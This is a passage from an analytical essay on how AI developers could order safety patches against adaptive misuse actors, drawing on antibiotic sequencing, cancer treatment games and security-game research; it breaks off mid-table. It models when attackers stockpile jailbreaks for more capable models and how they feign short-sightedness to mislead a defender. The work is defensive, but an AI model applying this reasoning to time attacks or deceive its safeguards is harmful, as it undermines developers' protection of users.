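Most of the evidence on repair in this area comes from tests that resemble replaying known attacks. Peng and colleagues prepared their altered attacks in advance and did not change them in response to the trained filter. Ming and colleagues scored their filter on threats that had already appeared in customers' traffic. Both studies measured whether a repair stops a known kind of attack, but neither tracked what the attackers tried next. A filter could score well on such tests because the repair succeeded, but it could also score well if the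 actors had all moved elsewhere.

One alternative is to simulate attackers who respond, as *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) does for software patching. Neither side in the simulation has full information. The attacker estimates which patches are in place, partly by probing the system, and chooses targets accordingly. The defender estimates how far the attacker has got and reorders its patches as that estimate changes. It prioritizes vulnerabilities where the expected financial loss is large compared with the cost of patching.

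A ranking produced by simulation is only as good as the simulated attackers. A developer could test them on a patch it has already deployed by checking whether they respond as real actors did. If they don't, the developer has little reason to trust their responses to an untried patch.

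## Experiments on steering biological adaptation

Biologists have gone much further than AI developers in computing sequences against an opponent that adapts. Bacteria can't look ahead or read an announcement about the next drug, so foresight can't explain any failure of a planned sequence against them. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, some from laboratories and very little from patients.

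### Collateral sensitivity and fitness landscapes

Bacteria that become resistant to one drug sometimes become more vulnerable to another, which biologists call *collateral sensitivity*. The opposite is *cross-resistance*, where resistance to one drug also protects against another. *Evolutionary stability of collateral sensitivity to antibiotics* (2019) describes an ideal case for doctors, a "double bind" in which resistance to either of two drugs makes bacteria more vulnerable to the other.

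The equivalent for misuse actors would be a patch that pushes them towards a method that another patch stops especially well. For example, a filter on single prompts might lead people to spread a request over many messages, which would give a monitor of whole accounts more evidence of misuse.

To predict such effects, biologists use a *fitness landscape*, which gives every genetic form of an organism a height according to how well it grows under a particular drug. Each mutation is a step up or down, and a form is a peak if every step from it leads down. Bacteria that reach a peak stay there, even if a higher one exists elsewhere. Each drug has its own landscape, so a form that is a peak under one drug may be on a slope under the next.

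The 2015 study by Nichol and colleagues used landscapes for 15 antibiotics, all from the same family as penicillin, that Mira and colleagues had measured in the bacterium *E. coli*. Each of four mutations is either present (1) or absent (0), which gives 16 forms from 0000 to 1111. In the model, the whole population has one form at a time, until a fitter form one step away replaces it. If $f(i)$ is the growth rate of form $i$, the probability that form $j$ replaces it is

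$$P(i \to j) = \frac{\bigl(f(j)-f(i)\bigr)^r}{\sum_k \bigl(f(k)-f(i)\bigr)^r},$$

where the sum runs over all the fitter forms $k$ that are one step from $i$. The number $r$ sets how strongly evolution prefers bigger improvements. Suppose one mutation would raise growth by 1 and another by 3. With $r = 0$ they are equally likely, with $r = 1$ the second has a 75 per cent chance, and as $r$ grows without limit the second always wins. That last case is greedy adaptation.

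In the model, a doctor gives each drug until the population reaches a peak. If the doctor doesn't know which of the 16 forms a patient has, and all are equally likely, ampicillin alone produces the most resistant form, 1111, with probability 0.62. Giving ampicillin with sulbactam first makes this outcome certain, because that combination's only peak is also 1111. But if the doctor gives cefprozil between the two, the population moves from 1111 to 0110. This is the lowest of ampicillin's three peaks, so the bacteria stay there when the doctor switches to ampicillin.

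The first drug in that sequence turns every possible starting population into the form that best resists ampicillin. This looks like a mistake, but it lets the doctor predict what cefprozil will do next. A patch that leads all misuse actors to one known method could similarly help a developer that can't tell which methods they use now. It would also be dangerous, because they would all be using a strong method if the next patch failed.

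### How often an arbitrary order helps

Nichol and colleagues then simulated every sequence of one, two or three drugs before each of the 15 final drugs. They compared the chance of ending at the final drug's highest peak after each sequence with the chance under that drug alone.

| Drugs given before the final one | Chance rose, $r = 0$ | Chance fell, $r = 0$ | Chance rose, greedy | Chance fell, greedy |
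|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 57.3% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 22.2% |
| Two | 64.1% | 28.4% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Three | 65.6% | 27.5% | 71.2% | 19.2% |

Most sequences made high resistance more likely, and a random sequence was less likely to help if evolution was greedy. But for three of the 15 final drugs, one well-chosen earlier drug removed any chance of reaching the highest peak. Two earlier drugs could do this for six of the final drugs, and three could do it for seven.

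For some final drugs, even the best choice of earlier drugs did little to prevent high resistance. One was piperacillin with tazobactam, which hospitals often give after other drugs have failed. More than 90 per cent of the two-drug and three-drug sequences before it made high resistance more likely, and the best one lowered the chance only from 0.80 to 0.68.

The order of the drugs nearly always mattered. Swapping any two of the 15 drugs changed the final outcome for at least one starting form. Of a million pairs of randomly generated landscapes, only 0.132 per cent were unaffected by swapping.

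These results are a warning against deploying patches in an arbitrary order. Patching each misuse as it appears also produces an order, and a developer that hasn't studied the effects of that order can't assume they are harmless. But the percentages don't carry over to patches. The 15 drugs are closely related, so resistance to one often helps the bacteria survive another. Patches usually stay in force, unlike the drugs in these sequences. The study also scored only the final form of the bacteria, while a developer has to count the harm along the way too.

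Another limitation that matters for misuse actors is that the model allows only one mutation at a time, so its bacteria can never cross a valley between two peaks. In a very large population, as Nichol and colleagues point out, some cells acquire a second mutation before the harmful first one dies out, so they reach the other side without needing foresight.

A large crowd of misuse actors could do the same. In the case with methods A to E, greedy actors never go through B once it is worthless, although it leads to E. But if thousands of people try things more or less at random, a few may go through B, find E and tell the others. Bacteria can similarly pass resistance genes to one another.

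### Whether evolution repeats itself

A sequence is reliable only if the opponent responds to it the same way each time. Nichol, Rutter and colleagues (2019), in *Antibiotic collateral sensitivity is contingent on the repeatability of evolution*, tested this in a simulation and then in a laboratory.

The simulation used the same 15 landscapes. Bacteria started without any of the four mutations and evolved under one drug. The researchers then checked how well the evolved bacteria grew under each of the others. Of the 225 ordered pairs of drugs, 28 always produced collateral sensitivity and 94 always produced cross-resistance. Another 88 could produce either, depending on which mutations happened to come first.

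Small experiments can easily mislead here. Suppose a researcher evolves bacteria once under each drug and randomly picks a pair of drugs that showed collateral sensitivity. In the simulation, there is a 51 per cent chance that the first drug will cause cross-resistance to the second the next time bacteria evolve under it.

In the laboratory, the researchers grew 60 populations of *E. coli* from the same parent strain under the antibiotic cefotaxime. They spread the bacteria on plates with a rising concentration of the drug and moved the most resistant colonies to a fresh plate once a day, ten times in all. Then they tested all 60 populations against eight other drugs.

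Collateral sensitivity was rare. It was most likely for ticarcillin with clavulanate, at an estimated chance of 1 in 30. Cross-resistance to two of the other drugs was almost universal. For piperacillin and gentamicin, the most common result was no change.

Genetic sequencing of 12 populations helped to explain the spread. Six had a mutation in the main resistance gene, with four different mutations among them. The other six had no mutation in that gene but had also become more resistant. Only one of the 12 became significantly more vulnerable to three of the other drugs, and it had a mutation that none of the others had.

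A developer would need to observe many actors before relying on a trap. If three groups out of three enter it, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that more than 37 per cent of such groups would. To raise that 37 per cent to 95 per cent at the same confidence, it would need to see 59 groups out of 59 enter. Both calculations assume that the groups act independently, and 59 groups that follow the same online forum provide little more evidence than one.

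Bacteria are hard to predict partly because mutations are random and bacteria take whichever helpful one arrives first. Misuse actors may be easier to predict if they compare all the reachable methods and choose the best, because actors who started from the same method would then all switch to the same new one. But many people probably use the first workaround they find, which is closer to what bacteria do. A laboratory also has a great advantage over a developer because it can run the same sequence on 60 copies of a population, while a developer can deploy its patches to the public only once before the public has changed.

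### Traps that fade

More recent laboratory work casts doubt on whether collateral sensitivity lasts. In *Evolutionary trajectories determine feasibility of collateral sensitivity-based antibiotic treatment strategies*, Chauhan, Enkvist and colleagues (2025) built *E. coli* strains with resistance mutations, nearly all common in patients. Across 13 strains and 23 antibiotics, they found 38 cases of increased resistance and only two of collateral sensitivity, both weak. They then built 64 strains covering every combination of six mutations that give resistance to ciprofloxacin, and none was more vulnerable to gentamicin.

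Collateral sensitivity did appear when the researchers let bacteria evolve resistance to ciprofloxacin in the laboratory. Of 150 samples from 30 populations, 43 had become more vulnerable to gentamicin. The effect was most common in the smallest populations that could still reach full resistance. Small populations tend to become resistant through common mutations that disable a gene and slow growth. Large ones also produce rare mutations that give resistance with little loss of fitness, and cells with those mutations outcompete the rest.

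Developers may meet the same bias when they use a small team of testers to predict where people will go after a patch. The testers will probably find the common, clumsy workarounds, but the public, being much larger, may find a rare one that works better. If so, the trap that caught the testers will catch no one.

The vulnerable bacteria also grew slowly, doubling every 34 minutes on average, compared with 23 minutes for the others. Chauhan and colleagues grew 30 populations of the vulnerable bacteria for 100 generations without antibiotics, and 15 evolved to grow faster. In nine of those, sensitivity to gentamicin weakened or disappeared.

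Misuse actors in a trap would have a similar reason to leave, because by definition they gain little there. Bacteria needed random mutations to recover, but a person may only need to notice that the method is poor. So a plan can fail even with perfect retention, if the weakness it was meant to exploit disappears. A developer that relies on such a weakness should have the second patch ready before it deploys the first.

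The same first drug can also have opposite effects on different species. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, eight of nine populations that evolved under ciprofloxacin became more vulnerable to gentamicin. In *Acinetobacter baumannii*, none became more vulnerable and six of nine became more resistant. Fraudsters and state-backed hackers could easily differ as much in how they respond to a filter, so a developer would need to check a planned patch order against each group.

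### Sequences compared with other treatments

A sequence of drugs may help even without collateral sensitivity. *Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity* (2022) supports the view that the sequence can matter for other reasons. *Sequential antibiotic therapy in the laboratory and in the patient* (2023) explains the rationale for frequent switching, which is that bacteria find it hard to adapt to an environment that keeps changing. *High potency of sequential therapy with only β-lactam antibiotics* (2021) reports good results for sequences of β-lactams, the family of drugs in which Nichol and colleagues found many harmful orders.

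If the same held for misuse actors, a developer could get some benefit from changing its filters often, even without knowing what those actors would try next. But unlike bacteria, people can notice that a filter is active only every other week and wait until it is off.

Switching drugs within one patient also differs from *cycling* them across a hospital, where doctors periodically change the default drug but each patient ideally receives only one. Most patches are closer to hospital cycling, because they apply to all users at once, whatever methods those users have tried before. Nichol and colleagues cite models in which cycling had no significant benefit over giving different drugs to different patients. A developer could similarly apply different filters to different accounts, though an actor with many accounts could compare them.

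*Sequential Phage Delivery Can Outperform Cocktails by Delaying Cross-Resistance Evolution* (2026) compared giving bacteria two phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, in sequence with giving both at once. Over two weeks in the laboratory, some sequences of the phages λ and T2 controlled the bacteria better than the mixture because they delayed or limited the evolution of resistance to both phages. The paper leaves open how general or predictable the effect is.

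For a developer with two finished patches, this raises the possibility that deploying both at once pushes actors to look for a single method that defeats both. But the comparison is loose, because a phage multiplies as long as it finds bacteria to infect and can evolve along with them, while a filter doesn't change unless the developer changes it.

### Planning with a simulator

Sandholm's proposal led to a simulated test on the immune system. In *Sequential Planning for Steering Immune System Adaptation* (2016), Kroer and Sandholm tried to steer which of two broad types T cells develop into. *Effector* cells fight infections and tumours, and *regulatory* cells hold them back. A cancer patient would benefit from more effector cells, and a patient whose immune system attacks the body from more regulatory ones.

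The study used a T cell simulator that immunologists had built and calibrated with laboratory experiments. The simulator represents a cell by 59 on-off variables, which gives about $5.8 \times 10^{17}$ possible states. The planner could raise, lower or leave alone each of four signals, so it had $3^4 = 81$ possible actions at each step. It could measure only two proteins before each new action, partly because medical tests cost money.

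The planner used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which finds a plan by sampling possible futures. In each run it picks an action, lets the simulator calculate what happens, picks another, and continues to the end of the plan. It then records the final score for every action it took on the way. At each decision, it picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{w_a}{n_a} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_v}{n_a}}.$$

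Here $n_v$ is the number of times the planner has reached a given point, $n_a$ is the number of times it has tried action $a$ there, and $w_a$ is the sum of the scores that followed. The first term is larger for actions that have scored well, and the second is larger for actions the planner has rarely tried. Suppose $c = 1$, and the planner has tried one action ten times with an average score of 0.6 and another twice with an average of 0.5. The formula gives 1.10 for the first and 1.61 for the second, so the planner tries the second again. After 3,000 runs, it keeps the actions with the best average scores.

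For regulatory cells, two-step plans scored higher than the best single action, and three-step plans scored higher still. The best single action was to set stimulation of the T cell's receptor to high. When the simulated cells had plenty of time to respond, the two-step plans switched on a signalling protein called TGFβ and then set receptor stimulation to high.

For effector cells, one well-chosen action reached the highest possible score. Plans with more steps did slightly worse, because the planner had many more combinations to search in the same number of runs. The cells, the simulator and the available actions were the same for both goals, so the value of planning ahead depended on the goal. A developer should first find the best single patch, then check how much a longer plan would improve on it.

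The two-step plans also involve a trade-off between waiting and monitoring. When the planner waited long enough after the first action, the cells settled into a single observable state, so the second action could be the same every time. When it acted sooner, the cells could be in any of three or four states, and each needed a different response. A developer that waits for actors to settle after a patch can use a simpler plan with less monitoring, but the harm continues during the wait.

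Kroer and Sandholm note that this method doesn't require a short-sighted opponent. The planner only needs a simulator that produces responses, so a developer could include strategic actors in it. Calibrating the simulator is the hard part. Biologists can do it by repeating an experiment on cells, which are unaware of being studied, but nobody has comparable data on misuse actors. Unlike misuse actors, T cells also have no stake in resisting the treatment. Kroer and Sandholm evaluated their plans in the same simulator that produced them and left laboratory tests to future work.

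### Cancer treatment as a game with an evolving follower

Cancer researchers have modelled treatment as a Stackelberg game in which the doctor commits first. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli et al., 2023) defines a *Stackelberg evolutionary game* as one between a leader who reasons and followers who evolve. The leader may be a doctor treating a tumour, or a fisheries manager whose fish evolve a smaller adult size because of heavy fishing.

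Let $m$ be the dose, $u$ the tumour's level of resistance and $Q$ the patient's quality of life. Under dose $m$, resistance evolves to $u^*(m)$, and at resistance $u$ the tumour settles at size $x^*(m,u)$. A doctor who foresees changes in the tumour's size but not in its resistance treats $u$ as fixed and chooses the $m$ that maximises $Q(m, u, x^*(m,u))$. Resistance then changes, the doctor adjusts the dose, and this continues until neither changes any more. A doctor who also foresees the evolution of resistance chooses

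$$m_S = \arg\max_m\, Q\bigl(m,\, u^*(m),\, x^*(m, u^*(m))\bigr).$$

*Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* (Salvioli, Garjani and colleagues, 2024) simulated these two doctors alongside a third, who always gives the highest dose the patient can tolerate, as is standard for most cancers that have spread. The doctor who foresaw evolution used the lowest dose, caused the least resistance and achieved the best quality of life. The doctor who gave the highest dose caused the most resistance and achieved the worst quality of life.

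Anticipating evolution may add very little, however. In one case that Stein and colleagues worked out, the patient's quality of life was 0.466 with the doctor who foresaw resistance and 0.463 with the one who foresaw only the tumour's size, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. They also proved that the two doctors sometimes choose the same dose, for example when the dose doesn't affect which level of resistance evolves, or when the doctors care only about the tumour's size and the cells compete only through their total number.

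In the second case, evolution has already brought resistance to the level that makes the tumour as large as possible under that dose. A slight change in resistance then barely affects the tumour's size, so the doctor gains nothing by taking that change into account. The same applies to a developer that measures harm by the actors' gain and adjusts a filter's strictness gradually. If the actors already use the best version of their method, small changes to it hardly affect their gain. This fits the earlier result that a planner loses little by being short-sighted in a zero-sum game against learners who can switch freely.

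A dose or a patch can also have more than one stable outcome. Ganzfried (2026), in *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium*, considers a leader whose followers settle into a pattern that no rare mutant can invade. If several such patterns are possible, the leader can plan for the best or the worst. A developer that can't tell which method misuse actors will settle on after a patch would be wise to plan for the worst one.

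These games choose one constant dose, so they are more relevant to how strict a patch should be than to the order of patches. Salvioli and colleagues describe a related trial by Zhang and colleagues that varied treatment over time in men with advanced prostate cancer. Doctors gave the drug abiraterone until a blood marker of the tumour fell below half its initial level, stopped until the marker returned to the initial level, and then started again.

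The median time before the cancer progressed was about 30 months, compared with about 14 months under standard treatment. The cancer had progressed in 12 of the 16 patients by the time Salvioli and colleagues wrote, and the other four were still going through the cycle after six years. Sixteen patients are too few for firm conclusions, and another trial is now repeating the protocol with nearly 200. In other trials, which are closer to a planned sequence, doctors shrink the tumour below a critical size with one treatment and then switch to others meant to destroy what is left.

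The prostate trial is the strongest evidence here that holding back treatment can help real patients, but its mechanism probably doesn't carry over to misuse. In Salvioli and colleagues' model, resistance slows a cell's growth, and sensitive cells, which the drug can still kill, compete with resistant ones and keep their numbers down. Killing all the sensitive cells removes that competition. In misuse, a person who uses a weak attack method does nothing to hold back someone with a strong one, and may even help them by sharing what they learn.

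## Testing whether misuse actors look ahead

Unlike bacteria, misuse actors may plan ahead, and a trap works reliably only against those who don't. To find out how the misuse actors it faces choose their methods, the developer has to use records that mostly show the methods they chose.

### Signs of lookahead

A greedy actor who finds a better method uses it straight away. A strategic actor often does the same, so most choices don't show which type an actor is. The developer needs to look at choices where the two types would act differently, such as one in the case with methods A to E. Once the developer has patched B and then A, a greedy actor goes to C, while a strategic actor who expects a patch on C goes to B to reach E.

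But a strategic actor who doesn't expect that patch also goes to C, because two rounds there are worth 12 and the route through B is worth only 8. Going to C is therefore weak evidence of greed. Going to B is better evidence of lookahead, unless the actor simply hadn't heard that B no longer worked.

Some actors also spend resources on things that don't benefit them yet, as the operators affiliated with Alibaba apparently did with their second pool of accounts. This is a form of lookahead, but it doesn't show that the operators were saving attack methods for later.

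An actor who is saving a jailbreak for a more capable model might try it once, get a full answer, go back to a weaker method for five months, and then use the jailbreak heavily in the week that model comes out. An actor who had no use for the jailbreak in those months could leave the same record. Comparing many actors would help separate these explanations, because strategic actors should wait longer with jailbreaks that are likely to last, while people who are merely busy or forgetful have no reason to.

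A burst of attacks after a release is weak evidence that actors were saving them, because a more capable model also gives greedy actors, who don't look ahead, more to gain. The developer should rerun the new attacks on the previous model, with the patches that were in force before the release. Nobody was saving the attacks that fail in this test, since they would not have worked before the release. Those that succeed may have been saved or only recently found, so their share of the new attacks is an upper limit on the share that actors had saved.

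The developer could then look at the release of a model that is cheaper but no more capable. Such a release also attracts attention, but it gives misuse actors no reason to use a saved attack. If old but previously unseen attacks appear only after releases that add capability, it becomes more likely that actors were saving them.

### When it pays to save a jailbreak

The timing model in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* predicts how long a strategic actor would wait. As before, $h$ is the jailbreak's half-life and $\tau$ is the doubling time of model capability, both in months. A jailbreak that would earn \$100 today would earn \$200 after one doubling and \$300 after two. The expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is

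$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right).$$

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, which falls at a constant relative rate of $\ln 2/h$ a month. The second is its value if it works, which grows at a relative rate of

$$\frac{1/\tau}{1+\Delta/\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau+\Delta}.$$

This rate shrinks as the wait gets longer. Waiting a little more pays as long as value grows faster than the chance of success falls, so the best moment comes when the two rates are equal:

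$$\frac{1}{\tau+\Delta^*} = \frac{\ln 2}{h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^* = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h}{\ln 2} - \tau\right).$$

The formula takes the maximum with zero because a delay can't be negative. The table gives the best delay for several half-lives, using the post's doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value (using it now = 1) |
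|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 months | 1.5 months | 78% | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

With a half-life of four months, perfect timing adds only 4 per cent, so many actors who could plan ahead would lose almost nothing by acting greedily. The last row assumes that capability keeps doubling at the same pace for almost seven years, so it should not be taken literally.

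### The model's assumptions

The post assumes that value is linear in the number of doublings, but notes that this may be wrong in either direction. If value doubled each time capability did, the expected value would be $2^{\Delta/\tau - \Delta/h}$. An actor would then wait forever if $h$ were greater than $\tau$, and otherwise use the jailbreak at once. If value stopped growing after two doublings, an actor with a half-life of 12 months would wait 8.6 months instead of 13.

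Today's models are useless for some tasks, and the post's author expects skilled groups to start attacking models only once the models are good enough for their purposes. Such a group would appear in a developer's logs as a newcomer with a strong method, and could be mistaken for one that had been holding the method back.

Capability also increases with each model release, but a release may break a saved jailbreak. Suppose an attack is worth one unit on the current model and one more unit on each new model, and the jailbreak carries over to each new model with probability $q$. Waiting for the first new model is worthwhile if $2q > 1$, and waiting for the second is worthwhile if $3q > 2$. An actor with $q = 0.7$ would wait for the second release before attacking, so a developer that looks for saved attacks only after the first release could miss her.

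The formula also counts a single use. Real actors can use a jailbreak until it stops working, and saving it makes sense only if use shortens its life. Let $h$ be the half-life of an unused jailbreak and $g$ its half-life once the actor starts using it. If she gains $1 + t/\tau$ a month at time $t$ for as long as it works, her expected total from starting after $\Delta$ months is

$$2^{-\Delta/h}\,\frac{g}{\ln 2}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau} + \frac{g}{\tau \ln 2}\right),$$

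and the best delay becomes

$$\Delta^* = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h-g}{\ln 2} - \tau\right).$$

With $h = 12$, a misuse actor does best to wait about four months, rather than 13, before using a jailbreak that lasts six months in use. If the jailbreak lasts just over nine months in use, she does best to start using it now.

Rivals also shorten the time an actor waits before using a jailbreak. The half-life already includes the chance that another group finds the same jailbreak and reports it, but on the assumption that this is a chance event, equally likely every month. If two actors know that they hold the same jailbreak and that the first use will make it stop working, neither waits, because each wants to go first. The possibility of an unknown rival also shortens the best delay. If patches alone give the jailbreak a half-life of 12 months and rivals alone would give it one of 6 months, the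 combined half-life is $1/(1/12 + 1/6) = 4$ months, and the best delay falls from 13 months to six weeks.

Finally, the post assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards after they discover an attack, but concedes that very common jailbreaks sometimes work on new models. If nobody patches a jailbreak, an actor loses nothing by using it, so she has no reason to save it. Safeguards do seem to have been improving. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* found that models' answers became less toxic over time while the toxicity of users' attacks stayed stable. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher who tests safeguards says that one model took the team over seven hours to break, which was a big change, though the team had still broken every model it tried to test. The researcher credits effort and investment more than smarter models for the improvement, so half-lives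 probably differ a good deal between companies.

### Evidence of stockpiling

The claim that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks is still a conjecture. The post bases it on an analogy with software exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of flaws in software. Some groups do stockpile exploits. The post cites an estimate by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, that *zero-days*, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, have a median survival time of about five years.

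*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presents the data behind that estimate. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all from a private research group that served as a proxy for a nation-state. The flaws remained undisclosed for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws the group held.

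These figures are a rough check on the post's assumption of a constant half-life. If the half-life were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that a quarter of the flaws become public within 2.0 years and a quarter last more than 9.6 years. The 9.6-year figure is very close to the data, but somewhat more flaws became public early than the assumption predicts.

However, the comparison is weaker evidence of stockpiling than it seems, because an exploit's long survival shows only that a group could have kept it in reserve. The Intercept (2017) described the exploits in the database as "actively used in hacking operations". If they lasted for years while in use, then $g$ was nearly as long as $h$, and under the extended formula the group does better to use them at once.

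Exploits may also be easier to replace than their long lives suggest. Ablon reported that developers built more than 70 per cent of them in 31 days or less. An actor who can build another in a month loses little by revealing one. But *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), RAND's announcement of the research, attributes most of an exploit's price to its inherent value, short supply and other factors, rather than to the labour of building it. Building an exploit also requires a suitable flaw, and suitable flaws may be what is scarce.

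Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* said that the collection is small and may be unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, not how often rival spies found them in secret. Another RAND study gives much shorter average life spans of 1,115 and 1,078 days, or about three years, for flaws in two categories of IT infrastructure software.

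Jailbreaks could easily be even shorter-lived, because an AI developer runs the model on its own servers, where it can read the prompts and update a filter for everyone at once. It also replaces the whole model every few months. A company that sells software seldom sees the attacks on its customers' machines, and customers may take months to install a patch.

A developer could measure $h$ directly by having testers collect working jailbreaks, keep them away from the public service, and retry them after every update. If 40 of 100 still worked after six months, the half-life would be about 4.5 months and the best delay just over two months. *Kaplan–Meier analysis*, which Ablon used for the exploits, can estimate survival even though some jailbreaks will still be working when the study ends. The testers' jailbreaks may differ from those of a well-funded group, but even a rough figure would be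 better than using one from software.

None of the cases described earlier from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports involves a jailbreak held back for a later model. The Russian-speaking criminal who sought access to an unreleased Claude model was trying to get a better model early rather than waiting for it.

### Actors who pretend to be short-sighted

An actor can fool even a good test if they know about it. Researchers have studied this problem in *security games*, where a defender decides how to guard several targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The defender often doesn't know what the attacker wants and infers it from past attacks, so the attacker can choose attacks that mislead the defender.

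*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on the first target and 1 from a successful attack on the second. A defender who knows these gains guards the first target three quarters of the time, so an attack on it succeeds a quarter of the time. The attacker's expected gain is then 3/4 and the defender's expected loss is 1/4.

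Now the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1 to him. The defender learns to split the guard's time equally, so an attack on the first target succeeds half the time. This doubles the attacker's expected gain to 3/2 and the defender's loss to 1/2. More data wouldn't help the defender, because an attacker who keeps pretending behaves exactly like one who values the targets equally.

Gan and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind, an attacker who can imitate any preferences can always do best by leading the defender to the plan that guards against the worst case. The defender could have computed that plan without learning anything about the attacker. In randomly generated games, ignoring such manipulation did very little harm unless the attacker could pretend that his gain was always the defender's loss, in which case it did much more.

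This attacker hides his preferences but not how far he looks ahead. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the problem of patch sequences, because its defender wrongly assumes that the attacker is myopic. The attacker gives up some early gain by choosing a target that a myopic attacker with different preferences would choose. The defender then guards the wrong targets, and the attacker profits in later rounds.

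Nguyen and colleagues simulated 220 random games with three rounds, five targets and two possible types of attacker. The defender suffered what they call a significant loss when it treated the attacker's choices as honest, and the loss shrank drastically when it allowed for deception. Attackers lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had enough guards for nearly all of them. For a simple version with two targets, two types and one guard, they proved that the game has an equilibrium in which even an attacker who cares about the future plays myopically, so myopic play in that game does not rule out an attacker who looks ahead.

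*Behavioral Learning in Security Games* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2023) studies a perfectly rational attacker who pretends to make the mistakes of an ordinary person, which is related to pretending to be short-sighted but not the same. The defender retrains its model of the attacker before each round. Across 60 random games with 12 targets, four rounds and rewards of up to 10, the attacker gained an average of 1.03 per round when pretending and 0.03 when not. The defender suffered a significant loss when the attacker pretended.

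The attacker in those games knew which kind of model the defender was training. If he guessed the model wrong instead, his gain fell to 0.41 or 0.20, and in one pairing of models he did worse than if he had been honest. A developer that keeps its methods of analysis secret is therefore harder to fool, but it can still be fooled. The attacker also gained less per round over eight rounds than over four.

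Nguyen and Yadav (2022), in *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response*, found that a similar deception raised the attacker's gain by 61 per cent. They also note that the attacker has no incentive to deceive in zero-sum games, and the contest over patches is zero-sum if harm equals the actors' gain. Their zero-sum result may not apply here, because the attacker in their game must keep up the deception permanently, while a misuse actor can drop it once the developer relies on it.

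The earlier example with patches P, Q and R shows when this test is useful. Applying P and then Q held greedy actors to a total of 9 by trapping them at method B. A strategic actor would respond to P by switching to C, and the developer's best second patch would then leave her with 6 + 5 = 11. A developer that knew she was strategic would start with R instead and hold her to 10.

Suppose the developer tries P on a small problem first, and later faces a similar problem with $k$ times the payoffs. If the actor goes to C in the trial, she gains 11 but gives herself away, and later gains $10k$. If she acts greedily in the trial, she gains only 9, but the developer trusts its trap and she later gains $11k$. Pretending pays if

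$$9 + 11k > 11 + 10k,$$

which means $k > 2$. A trial is therefore more convincing when its stakes are close to those of the real case. With methods that could help someone kill people, no responsible developer would run such a trial, so the assumption of greed is hardest to check where a mistake would do the most damage.

All these studies involve a single attacker who bears the loss from pretending and gets the whole benefit. One fraudster among thousands can't change what the developer concludes about the whole group, so she would lose by pretending. The danger comes mainly from large groups that the developer tracks individually and from smaller groups that coordinate.

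### Opportunists, criminal groups and states

Opportunists mostly use methods that other people have posted, and they gain little by saving a public jailbreak for later because someone else's use will soon get it patched. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* found that the complexity of jailbreak attempts didn't follow a power law, in which a few attempts would be vastly more complex than the rest. That suggests practical limits on what opportunists invent. A developer can use its own logs to test whether opportunists are greedy, by measuring how soon after a patch they adopt the best method then circulating and whether they ever choose one with better prospects instead.

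Criminal groups have more to save but may be less able to wait, because they need income and the police may arrest them before the next model arrives. The risk of arrest shortens the wait as a rival would, so a group with a 12-month jailbreak and even odds of being shut down within six months should wait only six weeks. Market prices could be a better test of whether these groups look ahead than a developer's logs. If buyers pay extra for a jailbreak that nobody has used, and the premium rises before an expected release, they are probably paying for future use. Seized messages that date the discovery and first use of a jailbreak would be more direct evidence.

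States have the money and patience to wait, and the software data come from a group chosen to resemble a state. But a state that can stockpile exploits may not save jailbreaks, and the state-linked users in OpenAI's reports used ChatGPT for fairly ordinary work. A developer probably can't find out alone whether states save jailbreaks. It would need dated files from a captured server, a defector's account or intelligence from a friendly government to show that a group had a working jailbreak and chose to hold it.

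One documented case would prove that some state looks ahead, but there are so few state groups that finding no cases would prove little. Even if a perfect test of ten independent groups found no lookahead, the developer could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 26 per cent of such groups look ahead. In practice, a group that pretended not to look ahead would also pass the test.

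## Planning when some misuse actors look ahead

In the example with methods A, B and C, if the developer deploys patch P and then patch Q, greedy actors choose B and gain 7 in the first round, then only 2 in the second, for a total of 9. Actors who foresee both patches choose C instead. They give up 1 in the first round to gain 4 more in the second, for a total of 6 + 6 = 12. If the developer deploys R and then Q, foresight makes no difference because C is the best method in both rounds. Greedy and strategic actors both choose it and gain a total of 10.

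P then Q is therefore a bet that the actors are greedy. Compared with R then Q, it saves 1 if they are and costs 2 if they aren't. If a share $q$ of them are strategic, the average gain under P then Q is

$$9(1-q) + 12q = 9 + 3q,$$

which is below 10 only when $q$ is below one third.

### Choosing the second patch later

The developer can improve its odds by waiting to see where the actors go after P. Suppose they are all of one type, but the developer doesn't know which. If they went to B, it deploys Q, and they finish with 9. If they went to C, they are strategic, and it deploys R, which leaves them with 11. Strategic actors can foresee this reply too, but they still go to C, because B would give them only 9.

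| Plan | Greedy actors gain | Strategic actors gain |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 9 | 12 |
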